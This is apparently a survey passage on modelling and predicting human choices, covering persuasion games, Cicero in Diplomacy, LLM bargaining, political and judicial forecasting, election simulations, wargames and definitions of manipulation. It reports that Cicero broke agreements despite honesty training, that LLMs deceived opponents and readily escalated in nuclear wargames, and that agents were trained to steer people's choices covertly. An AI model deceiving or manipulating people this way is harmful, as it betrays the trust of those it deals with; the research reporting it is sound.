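The data consist of 87,204 choices by the 245 players who beat all six of their opponents. The researchers trained models on 210 of these players and tested them on the other 35, who had faced a different set of six opponents. A recurrent network predicted 82.6% of the choices correctly, more than a rule that predicts whatever most earlier players did after reading the same review. This score is not comparable with the 76.9% in the earlier study, because the models there had to predict several rounds ahead, while this network saw everything up to the current choice.

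To measure the effect of unfamiliar opponents, Shapira and colleagues also trained networks on just 34 players at a time. Accuracy was 81.8% when those players had faced the same experts as the test players and 80.2% when they had faced different ones, a drop of only 1.6 percentage points. The change of experts was mild, because they all followed simple fixed rules and drew on the same set of hotels. The players were probably also more alike than usual, since the data left out everyone who gave up.

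Adding simulated players to the training data raised accuracy to 83.6%. The simulated players started by choosing with simple rules, such as trusting an expert whose recent reviews had matched the hotels, and became more likely to make the right choice as a game went on. The improvement was largest, from 53.7% to 60.8%, in cases where 15 copies of the network, trained from different random starting points, had disagreed. Adding simulated players that didn't learn made no difference. People's tendency to work out what an expert is doing seems to carry over from one opponent to another, even though their responses to any particular trick may not.

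*Can LLMs Replace Economic Choice Prediction Labs?* (2024) explores training on choices made by language models instead of people, which are cheaper to collect. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* cites it as evidence that models trained this way can predict people better than models trained on human data alone.

A program can also use forecasts like these to choose what to say. *Designing an Automatic Agent for Repeated Language based Persuasion Games* (2021) presents an artificial expert that predicts how a person will react to each review. The expert then uses Monte Carlo tree search to pick the review that should lead to the most bookings over the whole game.

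### Cicero

The best-known program that combines forecasting, planning and conversation is Cicero, which the technology company Meta presented in the journal *Science* in 2022. It plays the full version of Diplomacy, with private messages between players. Suppose Cicero is playing France, and Germany promises to stay out of the neighbouring region of Burgundy. Cicero then goes through four steps:

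1. A network trained on human games takes in the board and the messages and forecasts every player's orders. Germany's promise makes an attack on Burgundy less probable.
2. A planner adjusts the forecasts towards moves that would benefit each player, using the piKL method from the no-press programs. If Germany would gain a lot by attacking, the probability of an attack goes back up. Cicero then picks its own orders in response to the adjusted forecasts.
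3. A language model trained on messages from human games writes messages that fit Cicero's plan and the orders it has in mind for the recipient. For example, it might suggest that Germany and France both move against England.
4. Filters remove messages that are nonsensical, contradict the plan or would give away too much.

Cicero repeats the process as new messages arrive. If it predicted players' moves from their messages alone, it would be easy to fool, because it would rate each promise about as reliable as promises usually are, even when the player had unusually much to gain by breaking it. Planning without the messages would make it miss real offers of help.

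Meta reported that Cicero scored more than twice the average of its human opponents across 40 games in an online league. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

Those scores don't show how much the conversation contributed. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran about two dozen more games between Cicero and people, totalling more than 200 hours of human play. They converted the messages into a formal representation of their meaning to separate talk about tactics from general conversation. Cicero consistently outplayed people but struggled with deception and persuasion, and the researchers conclude that it wins by strategy. This fits the earlier result that a related program could top a Diplomacy tournament without talking.

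Cicero did sometimes deceive people, although Meta had tried to train it to be honest. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey, documents games in which it broke agreements, and one in which it made a commitment it had never intended to keep. But a player can lie without being good at persuading people. Cicero's victories are therefore good evidence that planning with a model of human play works in a seven-player game, but much weaker evidence that a program can tell from a conversation what people will do.

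### Language models at the bargaining table

General-purpose language models can negotiate in words without a purpose-built system like Cicero's. Much of the recent research on them measures the deals they get. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), for example, compares how language models and people perform when they bargain under identical conditions. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) tested models in nine settings, including ones with deception or a monopoly. It found that the models' usual strategies often differed from what people prefer and that training on human preferences improved their bargaining. Its scores include the agent's own gain and its negotiating power, and a model could raise both by bargaining harder, without getting better at predicting the other side.

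*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* tests prediction on 10,050 decisions that people made while playing four kinds of game against language models. In the bargaining game, the two sides took turns proposing how to divide a sum that lost value every round. In the negotiation game, they haggled over a price without knowing what the item was worth to the other. In the persuasion game, the seller knew the quality of a product but the buyer didn't. The fourth kind consisted of two matrix games played ten times in a row. For each decision, the researchers gave a model the rules and the history of the game so far, and recorded the probability it assigned to each possible answer.

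The study compared 120 pairs of models. Each pair consisted of a base model, trained only to continue text, and the same model after alignment, which is further training that makes its answers more helpful and acceptable to people. The model whose forecasts had the higher correlation with people's choices won.

| Game | Human decisions | Wins for base models | Wins for aligned models |
|---|---|---|---|
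| Bargaining over a sum | 1,788 | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 3,180 | 32 | 4 |
| Price negotiation | 1,182 | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 3,900 | 81 | 13 |

Base models predicted people's choices better than aligned models in 213 of the 235 comparisons. Aligned models still did worse when asked to predict what a human would do, or to play a selfish or emotional character. But they predicted better than base models in the first round of these games and in the one-shot matrix games that Zhu and colleagues had collected. The researchers attribute this to alignment teaching a model how people think one should behave, which is a fair guide to a first move. Later moves depend more on what the other player has done. For example, someone who has just received two insulting offers may reject a reasonable third one.

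The win counts show which version of a model predicts better, but not whether either predicts well. The researchers left out comparisons in which neither model's forecasts reached a correlation of 0.3 with people's choices, or in which either model gave the permitted answers too little probability. The 120 pairs and four groups of games allow 480 comparisons, so these rules removed more than half. As with GPT-4's forecasts of experiments, forecasts can also correlate highly with people's choices and still be consistently too high. A negotiator who overestimated every offer's chance of acceptance would ask for too much.

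In the bargaining, persuasion and price games, the participants didn't know their opponent was a language model, because it appeared under a human name such as Alice. In the ultimatum game, people treated unfair offers from computers differently from unfair offers from people. A model that predicts these participants well could therefore be less accurate for people who know they are negotiating with an AI.

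## How well can political choices be predicted?

Political choices are easiest to predict when people have a lasting loyalty, such as party membership. Models predict the votes of legislators and judges somewhat better than simple rules do. Simulated voters reproduce past elections fairly well, but they forecast Senate races in the November 2026 US midterms less accurately than polls of real people did. There are no reliable figures for how accurately models predict leaders' decisions in a crisis, because crises are rare and differ from one another.

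Each kind of political choice has a simple forecast that a model should beat. Legislators usually vote with their party, and voters usually support the party they identify with. The US Supreme Court reverses more of the decisions it reviews than it upholds. When several leaders bargain over a policy, a reasonable first guess is the average of their preferred policies, weighted by their influence.

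### Legislators and the party line

Political scientists often model legislators with ideal points. Each legislator has a position x on a line, typically running from left to right, and each bill has a cut point c that separates the expected supporters from the expected opponents. A common version turns this into a probability:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(x − c)))

The number a sets how sharply the bill divides legislators, and it is negative if the left supports the bill. With a = 3 and a cut point c of 0, a legislator at 0.5 has an 82% chance of voting yes, and one at 0.1 has a 57% chance. A computer looks for the positions and cut points that make the recorded votes most likely.

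*The Issue-Adjusted Ideal Point Model* (2012) describes how this method, applied to US votes, recovers the familiar division between Democrats and Republicans. When a party splits, the method can predict votes better than party membership alone, because it predicts that the members closest to the other side will defect first. But two legislators with the same position always get the same forecast, even if one cares about farming and the other about defence.

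*Partition Decomposition for Roll Call Data* (2011) reports that models of this type get over 80% of all votes in US history right. On one bill in *The Issue-Adjusted Ideal Point Model*, the standard version got 377 of 408 votes (92%) right. Both figures are for votes used to fit the models, so they are not forecasts. A new bill has no cut point until people have voted on it. Kornilova, Argyle and Eidelman (2018), in *Party Matters*, therefore combined the text of a bill with facts about its authors. They also tested their model on later sessions of Congress, whereas earlier text-based models had been trained and tested within a single session.

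Language models can read a new proposal without any record of votes on it. *Political Actor Agent* (2024) uses them to simulate US legislators. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier, 2025) reports that such simulations have outperformed earlier methods in the two-party US system, and tests the approach in a multi-party system. Language models played 710 members of the European Parliament in 47 important votes from 2024. The prompt described the member, including their national party and European group (an alliance of national parties), and included speeches from the debate with names and parties removed.

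About 77% of the real votes were in favour, 17% were against and 6% were abstentions. Kreutner and colleagues scored the forecasts by weighted F1, on a scale from 0 to 1. For each option, F1 combines the share of the model's predictions that were right with the share of actual votes for that option that it predicted correctly. The weighted score averages these results, giving more weight to more common options. A forecaster who always predicts "for" is right 77% of the time but scores only 0.666, because they get zero for the other two options.

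| Forecast | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|
| Always "for" | 0.666 |
| Llama 3 70B, with the arguments in the speeches reversed | 0.753 |
| Llama 3 70B, with the real speeches | 0.772 |
| Llama 3 70B, with the real speeches and reasoning before each vote | 0.793 |

The model's training data ended before the first vote, so it could not have included the results. Reversing the speeches made the model's forecasts only slightly less accurate, which suggests that the forecasts depended mostly on who was voting and what the proposal was about. National party was the most useful fact about a member.

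The best version also identified the majority position of a European group 86% of the time. It did well on centre-left and liberal groups and worst on groups at either end of the political spectrum, and it almost never predicted an abstention. When it was not assigned a member to play, it voted for 43 of the 47 proposals, so some of its errors may come from its default leanings.

The "always for" baseline is easy to beat, and the study doesn't compare the model with a forecaster who knows each party's position in advance, as someone who follows the parliament closely often would. The results therefore show that a language model can work out much of the party line from a debate, but not that it can predict which members will break with it.

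### Judges

The US Supreme Court mostly reviews the decisions of lower courts, which it can affirm or reverse. Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2016) note in *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court* that lawyers' usual advice is to predict reversal. Over the 35 terms before their study, that prediction would have been right for 63% of cases and 57% of individual votes. Over the court's whole history it would have been a poor prediction, because reversals used to be much less common.

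Katz and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages the forecasts of many decision trees, each trained on a different sample of the data. Its inputs included the issue, the lower court, and how often each justice had voted to reverse, dissented or taken a liberal position. For each term from 1816 to 2015, they trained the model only on earlier terms. They compared it with a rule that predicts whichever outcome was most common in the previous ten terms.

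| Forecast | Case outcomes | Justices' votes |
|---|---|---|
| Always "reverse" (calculated from the totals) | 40% | 38% |
| Most common result of the previous ten terms | 67.5% | 66.2% |
| Random forest | 70.2% | 71.9% |

The model beat the ten-term rule by only 2.7 percentage points for cases and 5.7 for votes. The rule did have an unfair advantage, because the researchers had chosen ten as the number that worked best over the same two centuries. But the model's lead over both simple rules also shrank after John Roberts became chief justice in 2005. For a case before the present court, these results give little reason to use the model instead of simply predicting reversal.

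Some higher figures come from an easier task, predicting one justice's vote from the votes of the other eight. *DRAssist* (2025) describes a method by Guimerà and Sales-Pardo that predicts 83% of justices' votes this way, without any information about what the case concerns. The result shows how closely the justices' votes are connected, but the method can't forecast a case that the court hasn't decided.

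Recent work with language models tries to capture how justices differ. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) asks models to predict a justice's answer to the main legal question in a case. Some prompts include a profile that scores the justice's opinions on 14 tendencies, using only opinions that predate the case. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) asked models how they themselves would have voted in 1,749 cases decided since 2006. The models' votes were more alike than the justices' were, and most models agreed about equally often with justices appointed by either party. A model that votes this way would be a poor substitute for a justice at one end of the court, so a profile seems necessary.

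### Voters in past elections

In the best-known early simulation of voters, Argyle and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3, a language model from 2020, short descriptions of respondents to a long-running US election survey and asked it how each had voted. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports a 90% match with their actual choices. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) instead reports the result as correlations of 0.90 to 0.94.

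The descriptions included each person's party, which makes the 90% figure less impressive. Suppose nine in ten voters identify with a party and 95% of those vote for it. A forecaster who follows party identification and tosses a coin for the rest would be right 90.5% of the time. The task is harder in countries with more parties. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) discusses a simulation of the 2017 German election by von der Heyde and colleagues (2025). Their model relied heavily on party identification and overestimated support for the Greens and the Left.

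Bisbee and colleagues (2024) found two further problems, according to a summary by the polling company Verasight. The simulated answers varied far less than real ones, and the same prompt gave different results over three months. A forecast may not be reproducible if it comes from a commercial model that the developer keeps updating.

Later studies simulated whole elections. *FlockVote* (2025) reproduced the map of the 2024 US presidential election except for Nevada, which it gave to the Democrats by 0.17 points. *General Decision Models* (2026) simulated the same election in all 50 states and Washington, D.C. With GPT-4o-mini as the voters, it got 46 of the 51 results right, with an average error of 3.1 points in the Democratic share of the vote. With a decision model, which gives a probability for each option, it got 47 right, but the average error was 6.5 points. Simply assuming that every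 state would vote as it had in 2020 would have got 45 right, one fewer than the GPT-4o-mini simulation and two fewer than the decision model.

Results from other countries are mixed. For the 2021 Czech election, *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) reports errors similar to those of late polls. *Diagnosing Korean-Language LLM Political Bias via Census-Grounded Agent Simulation* (2026) predicted the winner in all three of the South Korean presidential elections it simulated but in neither of the two general elections. Its vote-share errors were nevertheless smaller in the general elections, averaging 4.9 points compared with 7.5 in the presidential elections, so the number of winners predicted correctly is a poor guide to how close the forecasts were.

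All of these elections were over before the studies appeared, so the results may have been in a model's training data. Totals can also be accurate even when predictions about individuals are wrong, because the errors can cancel out. Ku, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, therefore propose a stricter test and apply it to a survey from Taiwan's 2024 election. The model receives a person's answers to some questions and has to predict their answers to others.

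### Forecasts made before the vote

A model can't have memorised the result of an election that hasn't happened yet. *An AI polling startup makes its predictions for the 2024 US election* (Chua, 2024), published the day before the vote, reported forecasts by the company Aaru, which had simulated at least a thousand voters in each important state and fed them news. Aaru gave Trump a 62% to 73% chance of winning in three of the seven battleground states and made Harris a slight favourite in the other four, but Trump won all seven.

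The forecasts were right in three of seven states, slightly fewer than guessing would get on average. But they were cautious, and their average log loss was 0.64 nats, slightly better than the 0.69 of a coin flip. Neither figure is strong evidence, because the seven states tend to move together and so provide little more than one independent test.

Comparisons with real surveys were less favorable. FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people, unlike synthetic sampling* (2025) reports an earlier Verasight study in which simulated respondents were off by 4 to 23 points on approval of Trump and voting intentions for Congress. Errors reached 30 points for small groups such as Pacific Islanders.

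### The 2026 midterms

Verasight then tested simulated voters on 14 Senate races. It drew 1,000 profiles per state from a detailed model of the population, matched to the 2024 results and to recent figures on party identification. It had OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol give the probability of each vote, and fixed the forecasts five weeks before election day. The polling averages in the table are from the day it fixed the forecasts. Errors are for the margin between the two main parties, measured against preliminary results.

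| Forecast | Typical error (root mean square) | Average lean | Winners, out of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated voters | 8.3 points | 5.7 points too Republican | 9 |
| Polling averages | 6.4 points | 3.8 points too Republican | 10 |

Much of the error was a bias shared by all the races. Without it, the typical error would have been about 6.0 points for the simulation and 5.1 for the polls. With only 14 races, this gap could be due to chance. Verasight, which sells surveys of real people, had a commercial interest in the outcome. The test is still better evidence than the re-runs of past elections, because nobody could have adjusted the method to fit the result.

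The simulated voters had most demographic divides in the right direction, but the divides were too small, whereas Smith and colleagues at the Pew Research Center had found exaggerated divides. The results differ possibly because Verasight recorded a probability for each vote instead of a single answer, which avoids giving everyone in a group its most common choice. Errors were largest for young people, independents and people who hadn't voted in 2024. Forecasters most need a model for these voters, because party and past behaviour give the least guidance about them.

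A second simulation of the midterms was wrong in the opposite direction. Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026), in *Polling Without People*, gave simulated voters biographies, memories of major events and, in some cases, news. They estimated that Democrats would win the national vote for the House of Representatives by 18.7 points, compared with 8.7 in the polls, and took the gap as a sign of left-wing bias. According to Pew Research Center's *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (2026), the actual margin was a little less than 14 points, so the simulation overestimated it by about 5 points and the polls underestimated it by about as much.

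On that one number, the simulation did about as well as the polls. But Jonaitis and colleagues describe substantial uncertainty, and their estimate covers a single week. The two simulations also leaned in opposite directions in the same election year, which suggests the results depend heavily on how researchers build the simulated voters.

Election forecasters have to predict both whether a person will vote and for whom. Morris (2026), who co-wrote the Verasight report, argues that the polls failed in 2026 because pollsters mostly reached the right people but misjudged which of them would turn out. The models that relied most on people's past voting seem to have been the most wrong. Pew Research Center considers it too early to identify the cause, since records of who voted take time to compile. If Morris is right, this was a case of distribution shift, which would also affect a simulation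 matched to the 2024 electorate.

The article *ai polls are fake polls* makes the more basic objection that a poll's main purpose is to collect new information about what people think, while a simulated sample only processes existing information. A simulation can still forecast well when opinions are stable or when the news explains how they are changing. But if opinions change for unreported reasons, only asking people will reveal the change.

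### Leaders bargaining over a policy

Few people take part in a cabinet dispute or a treaty negotiation, so there is no large sample to learn from. In the 1980s, the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita developed a model that relies on expert estimates instead. Experts estimate each participant's preferred position on a scale from 0 to 100, power to influence the outcome, and salience, which is how much the participant cares about the issue. The model multiplies power by salience to get each participant's weight.

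In this example, a government has to decide how far to raise a tax:

| Participant | Position | Power | Salience | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance minister | 20 | 100 | 0.9 | 90 |
| Prime minister | 60 | 80 | 0.5 | 40 |
| Coalition partner | 90 | 60 | 0.5 | 30 |

The weighted average of the positions is 43. The weighted median, the position with no more than half the total weight on either side, is 20, because the finance minister, who holds that position, has more than half the weight. The model starts from the median because it would beat any other position in a vote with these weights. The program then simulates rounds of bargaining. In each round, every participant works out whether they would gain by putting pressure on another, given who would take which side. Those under enough pressure change their positions, and the process continues until further pressure no longer seems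 worthwhile.

The success rate of about 90% that supporters often cite for the model comes from Stanley Feder, a CIA analyst who reported it for the agency's use of a commercial version called Policon. Feder found that the agency's conventional forecasts were also right about 90% of the time, but that the model's forecasts were more specific about the policy that would result. A success rate also means little unless we know how many outcomes would have counted as correct.

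Critics point out that many of the forecasts came from private consulting work, so outsiders can't check how many failed. They also question how much of the accuracy comes from the experts. If the experts in the example put the finance minister's salience at 0.6 instead of 0.9, the weighted median rises from 20 to 60. Bueno de Mesquita replies that the model has often been right when the experts who supplied its numbers predicted something else.

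The weighted average is the natural baseline because it uses the same three numbers without simulating any bargaining. It moves only from 43 to 48 when the minister's salience changes. In *The European Union Decides* (2006), Thomson and colleagues compared many models on European Union decisions, and simple compromise forecasts like this one did at least as well as more elaborate bargaining models. Good information about what each participant wants, and how strongly, may therefore matter more than simulating how they bargain.

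### Wargames

Wargames let researchers observe many teams facing the same imaginary crisis. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, advise the US president during a confrontation with China near Taiwan. In the first part, the teams set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, the weapon had killed Chinese sailors by mistake, and the teams chose a response. The researchers also had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate teams in the same scenario, giving the simulated players the backgrounds of real ones.

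GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched the experts on 10 actions and GPT-4o on 9, so the newer models were less like the experts. A match means only that the difference was not statistically significant. With 48 real teams and 80 simulated ones, the rates for an action that about half the teams choose could differ by as much as 18 percentage points and still count as a match.

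All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely to let the AI weapon select targets. The models also responded to instructions in unexpected ways. GPT-3.5, for example, became more likely to fire on Chinese vessels when the briefing added the president's priorities, which included avoiding escalation.

The simulated discussions contained little real disagreement, and teams of pacifists chose much the same actions as teams of "aggressive sociopaths". This insensitivity to the players' characters is a serious weakness for forecasting, because forecasters model a particular leader on the assumption that another leader might act differently.

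Researchers have tested newer models in longer games with higher stakes. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play more than 300 turns of simulated nuclear crises. According to the summary in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), the models deceived their opponents, reasoned about what the other side was thinking, and all readily crossed the nuclear threshold. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends such tests to arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. This research measures how the models themselves behave, which matters if governments ask them for advice, but not how well they predict people's decisions.

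Leaders have not used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, so models that use them readily probably predict leaders' decisions poorly. The problem predates language models. Lamparth and colleagues cite earlier US military efforts to replace human players with computers, which made play more "rational" but increased nuclear use.

A perfect match with experts in a wargame would show only that a model can reproduce the range of advice they give in one written scenario. The model could forecast a real crisis only if the experts also chose as leaders do, and a wargame can't test that. The players risk nothing and choose from a list, and in this wargame the second part was the same whatever they had done in the first. A leader faces an opponent who reacts, and may fear losing office or starting a war. Wargames are more useful for finding a model's faults. If a model makes the same choices for a pacifist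 as for a sociopath in a game, there is little reason to trust its predictions about a real president.

### A rule designed to win votes

In the studies so far, researchers tried to forecast a political choice. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) instead used a model of people to design something they would vote for. Their experiment combined behavioural cloning, reinforcement learning and a real vote.

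Four people played an investment game for ten rounds. In every round, one player received 10 coins and the other three received equal amounts, often fewer than 10 coins each. Each player decided how many coins to keep and how many to put into a common fund, which grew by 60% before a rule divided it among the players. The table shows how three standard rules would divide the fund in a round where the players put in 11 coins, which grew to 17.6.

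| Player's coins | Contribution | Equal shares | In proportion to coins contributed | In proportion to the fraction contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 4.4 | 8.0 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 4 | 4.4 | 6.4 | 8.8 |
| 4 | 2 | 4.4 | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 0 | 4.4 | 0 | 0 |

Each rule has a weakness. With equal shares, players get back only 0.4 coins for each coin they contribute, so people gradually stop contributing. The second rule encourages contributions but preserves the initial inequality. The third favours players who started with less but gives the rich player little reason to contribute.

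The researchers first trained recurrent neural networks to imitate the contributions of people in earlier games. These virtual players also voted. Pilot studies had shown that people's votes depended most on their payouts relative to the coins they had received, so the probability of voting for rule A over rule B was

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.4(R_A − R_B)))

where R is the total of a player's relative payouts under each rule. A reinforcement-learning program then adjusted its own rule over 10,000 updates to win as many of these simulated votes as possible. Its opponent was the third rule in the table, which had beaten the other standard rules in simulated elections.

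New participants then played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, in random order, and voted on which to use in a final set of rounds for money. Each rule's share of the vote was the probability that the group would get it, so nobody could gain by voting against their real preference.

| Rival rule | Votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|
| Equal shares | 66.2% |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 60.8% |
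| In proportion to the fraction contributed | 54.5% |
| A rule trained on rational players | 57.2% |
| A person dividing the fund | 63.3% |

The fourth comparison tests whether the program needed a model of people. Koster and colleagues trained a second rule in the same way, but on virtual players that adjusted their contributions to earn as much as possible. When players started with unequal amounts, this rule gave most of the fund to the three poorer players, who together had most of the votes. In games with real people, the rich player soon stopped contributing, which left less for everyone, and the rule lost. When all four players started with the same amount, the two rules did about equally well. Imitating people therefore helped most where real people responded differently from the virtual players that maximized their earnings.

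The winning rule rewarded players for the fraction of their coins they contributed, but paid almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half. When inequality was greatest, however, it got 47.4% of the votes against the third rule in the table, which is not reliably different from a tie. The people who divided the fund in the last comparison had trained for about an hour and earned money for each vote, but they rewarded generous contributions by poorer players too little.

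The vote shares show that the human model was accurate enough to design a popular rule, but they don't measure how often it correctly predicted an individual's contribution or vote. The setting was also far simpler than politics, since everyone tried both rules before voting and there were no parties or campaigns. Koster and colleagues warn that a program trained to win majorities could sacrifice the interests of minorities, and they present the method as a way to develop proposals for elected representatives to consider, not as a form of government by AI. In later work they applied it to a shared resource that runs out if people take too much. The program again learned its policy from simulated people, and the researchers studied that policy and wrote a simpler rule that worked about as well and was more popular with players.

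## When does modelling people become manipulating them?

The risk of manipulation begins when a program uses a forecast of someone's choice to decide what that person sees, hears or earns. The forecast alone does not influence them. Most disputes about the definition of manipulation concern whether the influence must be hidden, whether it must exploit a weakness in the person's reasoning, and whether it must do harm. In experiments, programs have steered people towards target options using models that predicted their choices only moderately well. Tailoring political messages to each person has added little to their persuasiveness on average, but an average can hide large effects on a few vulnerable people.

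### Rival definitions

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as deliberately and covertly influencing someone's decision by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. Persuasion offers reasons that the person can weigh, and coercion leaves only one reasonable option, but people usually notice both. Lying is one form of manipulation. For example, someone who wants their partner to clean the house might falsely say that their mother is about to visit. Unlike a nutrition label, a cafeteria display that puts healthy food at eye level relies on a bias customers are unaware of, so it is plausibly manipulative even though no one lies. Susser and colleagues add that a large enough benefit may justify manipulation.

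The main objection to defining manipulation as hidden influence is that some manipulation is easy to see. In an example that Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, takes from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York. She feels guilty and cancels the trip, although his tactic is obvious. Klenk also objects that the definition makes manipulation depend on whether the victim notices it. If a car buyer notices that a salesperson is playing on their pride, the definition implies that the salesperson only tried to manipulate them and failed.

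Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. The manipulator chooses a method for its effect and doesn't care whether it shows the other person any reasons to act. Much ordinary selling is manipulative by this definition, which Klenk accepts because he doesn't assume that manipulation is always wrong.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), most definitions treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure that falls short of coercion. Each has trouble with some familiar cases. Defining manipulation as trickery, for instance, leaves out nagging that pressures people but doesn't trick them. Some philosophers conclude that no single definition can cover everything people call manipulation.

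A further problem with AI is that a system may manipulate people even though its designers never meant it to. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) discusses four factors that a definition of manipulation could use.

| Factor | Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Does the system earn more reward in training by changing people? | It may never act on the incentive, or may manipulate by chance without one |
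| Intent | Does the system behave as if it had planned the effect? | Researchers have no agreed way to measure this |
| Covertness | Are people unaware of how the system is trying to change them? | It is unclear how much they would have to know |
| Harm | Are people worse off than they would otherwise have been? | Someone has to judge which changes are bad and what would have happened without the system |

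Carroll and colleagues think influence probably has to be covert to count as manipulation. They call it persuasion if people know about it and accept it, and coercion if people know about it but do not accept it. The daughter who cancelled her trip is hard to place in this scheme, because she knew what her father was doing and he left her free to go.

### Three uses of a forecast

In the bargaining example, a seller infers from a buyer's opening offer whether the buyer's limit is 80 or 100, and then names a final price. The seller has an incentive to infer the limit correctly and plans for the result. The buyer may pay 20 more than necessary, and may not know that the seller has records of earlier sales. All four factors are present to some degree, yet few people would call this manipulation. The buyer can see the price and is as able as ever to decide whether to accept it. The seller exploits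 no weakness in the buyer's reasoning, so this is not manipulation under the definition by Susser and colleagues. The buyer might still have a complaint about privacy or fairness. If the seller falsely claimed that someone else was waiting to buy, that would be deception.

Choosing a persuasive true argument is harder to classify. Suppose a program that sells travel insurance can send one of two true messages. It predicts that a list of what the policy covers would persuade 20% of customers, and that news of a recent plane crash would persuade 30%. Carroll and colleagues use plane crashes as an example of how a true statement can be used to manipulate people by suggesting something false, here that flying is unusually dangerous. If the list had scored higher, the program would have sent it, and most definitions would class that as persuasion. Klenk's might not, because the program would have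 chosen the list only for its predicted effect, and would have sent the crash story if that had scored higher. By that standard, any program that only maximises persuasion is manipulative, even when its arguments are good.

A program can also exploit a known bias. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation described as having a 90% survival rate than the same operation described as having a 10% fatality rate. According to Susser and colleagues, a program that picks the wording to steer the patient towards one choice is manipulating the patient, even if the operation is the best option. A definition of manipulation that required harm would exclude this case.

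Defenders of such nudges reply that doctors have to use some wording, so influence is unavoidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of a crowded train, where a passenger can't avoid bumping into people but still isn't entitled to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes.

### A program that learned to steer choices

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) used a model of human choices as a tool for influencing people. They trained a recurrent neural network to predict the choices of 484 people who had repeatedly picked one of two squares, sometimes earning a reward. They then stopped training the network and had a reinforcement-learning agent practise influencing its choices.

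Before each of 100 choices, the agent decided whether each square would give a reward if picked. The agent earned its own reward whenever the simulated person picked the target square. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it couldn't favour the target by giving it more.

When 157 new people played against the trained agent, they picked the target square 70% of the time, rather than the 50% that might be expected when both squares are assigned the same total reward. People received a reward only if they picked the square it was assigned to at that moment, so the agent made the target look better than it was by choosing when to assign each reward.

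| Agent trained to steer | Tested on | Choices of the target |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated people | Simulated people | 76.4% |
| Simulated people | Real people | 70% |
| Q-learning programs | Q-learning programs | 73.4% |
| Q-learning programs | Simulated people | 58.1% |
| Simulated people | Q-learning programs | 55.2% |

An agent that had practised on Q-learning programs, which learn by the standard update rule, had much less influence on the simulated people. A textbook theory of learning was therefore a poor substitute for a model trained on human choices. Koster and colleagues found something similar when their rule for sharing money, trained on rational players, lost a vote among real players.

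The agent had less influence on real people than on the simulated ones. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest this may be because the two groups of participants differed. Distribution shift may also be a reason, because an agent designed to steer people creates patterns of reward that nobody in the original data had encountered.

Their next experiment tested self-control. On each of 350 trials, people had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one, which appeared 10% of the time. The agent set when the rare symbol would appear, without any information about the person's responses. The researchers trained it on a model of 770 people and then tested it on 139 new ones. They made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The effect is modest, but the agent controlled only the order of the symbols.

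The last experiment was closer to a negotiation. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units and could invest any part of them. The experimenter tripled the investment and passed it to the agent, which played the trustee and could send some of it back. One version of the agent learned to earn as much as possible, and another learned to make the two players' total earnings equal. Both trained on a model of 232 people who had played with a trustee that made random repayments.

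If a person invests x and the trustee returns a fraction f of the tripled amount, the person ends the round with 20 − x + 3xf and the trustee with 3x(1 − f). These are equal when

f = (4x − 20) / 6x

If the person invests 10, the fair repayment is one third of what the trustee receives, and each player ends with 20. If the person invests 20, it is one half, and each ends with 30. Below 5, no repayment can make the players equal, because the person keeps more than the trustee receives. Even an agent whose only goal is equal payoffs therefore has a reason to encourage people to invest.

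The selfish version, tested on 209 people, repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than the fair version or a trustee that repaid at random. The fair version, tested on 155 people, also repaid a lot early on when investments were low, but later matched its repayments to the investments. It produced a smaller gap in earnings than either of the others. Both versions used the same model of people and built trust in the early rounds, but they were trained to achieve different goals.

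### Altered explanations and hidden goals

Programs can also steer people by changing how they explain their advice. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) studied people who made yes-or-no judgements with help from an AI. In one task, participants judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The AI gave a recommendation and showed how much each fact about the person, such as age or education, had contributed to it.

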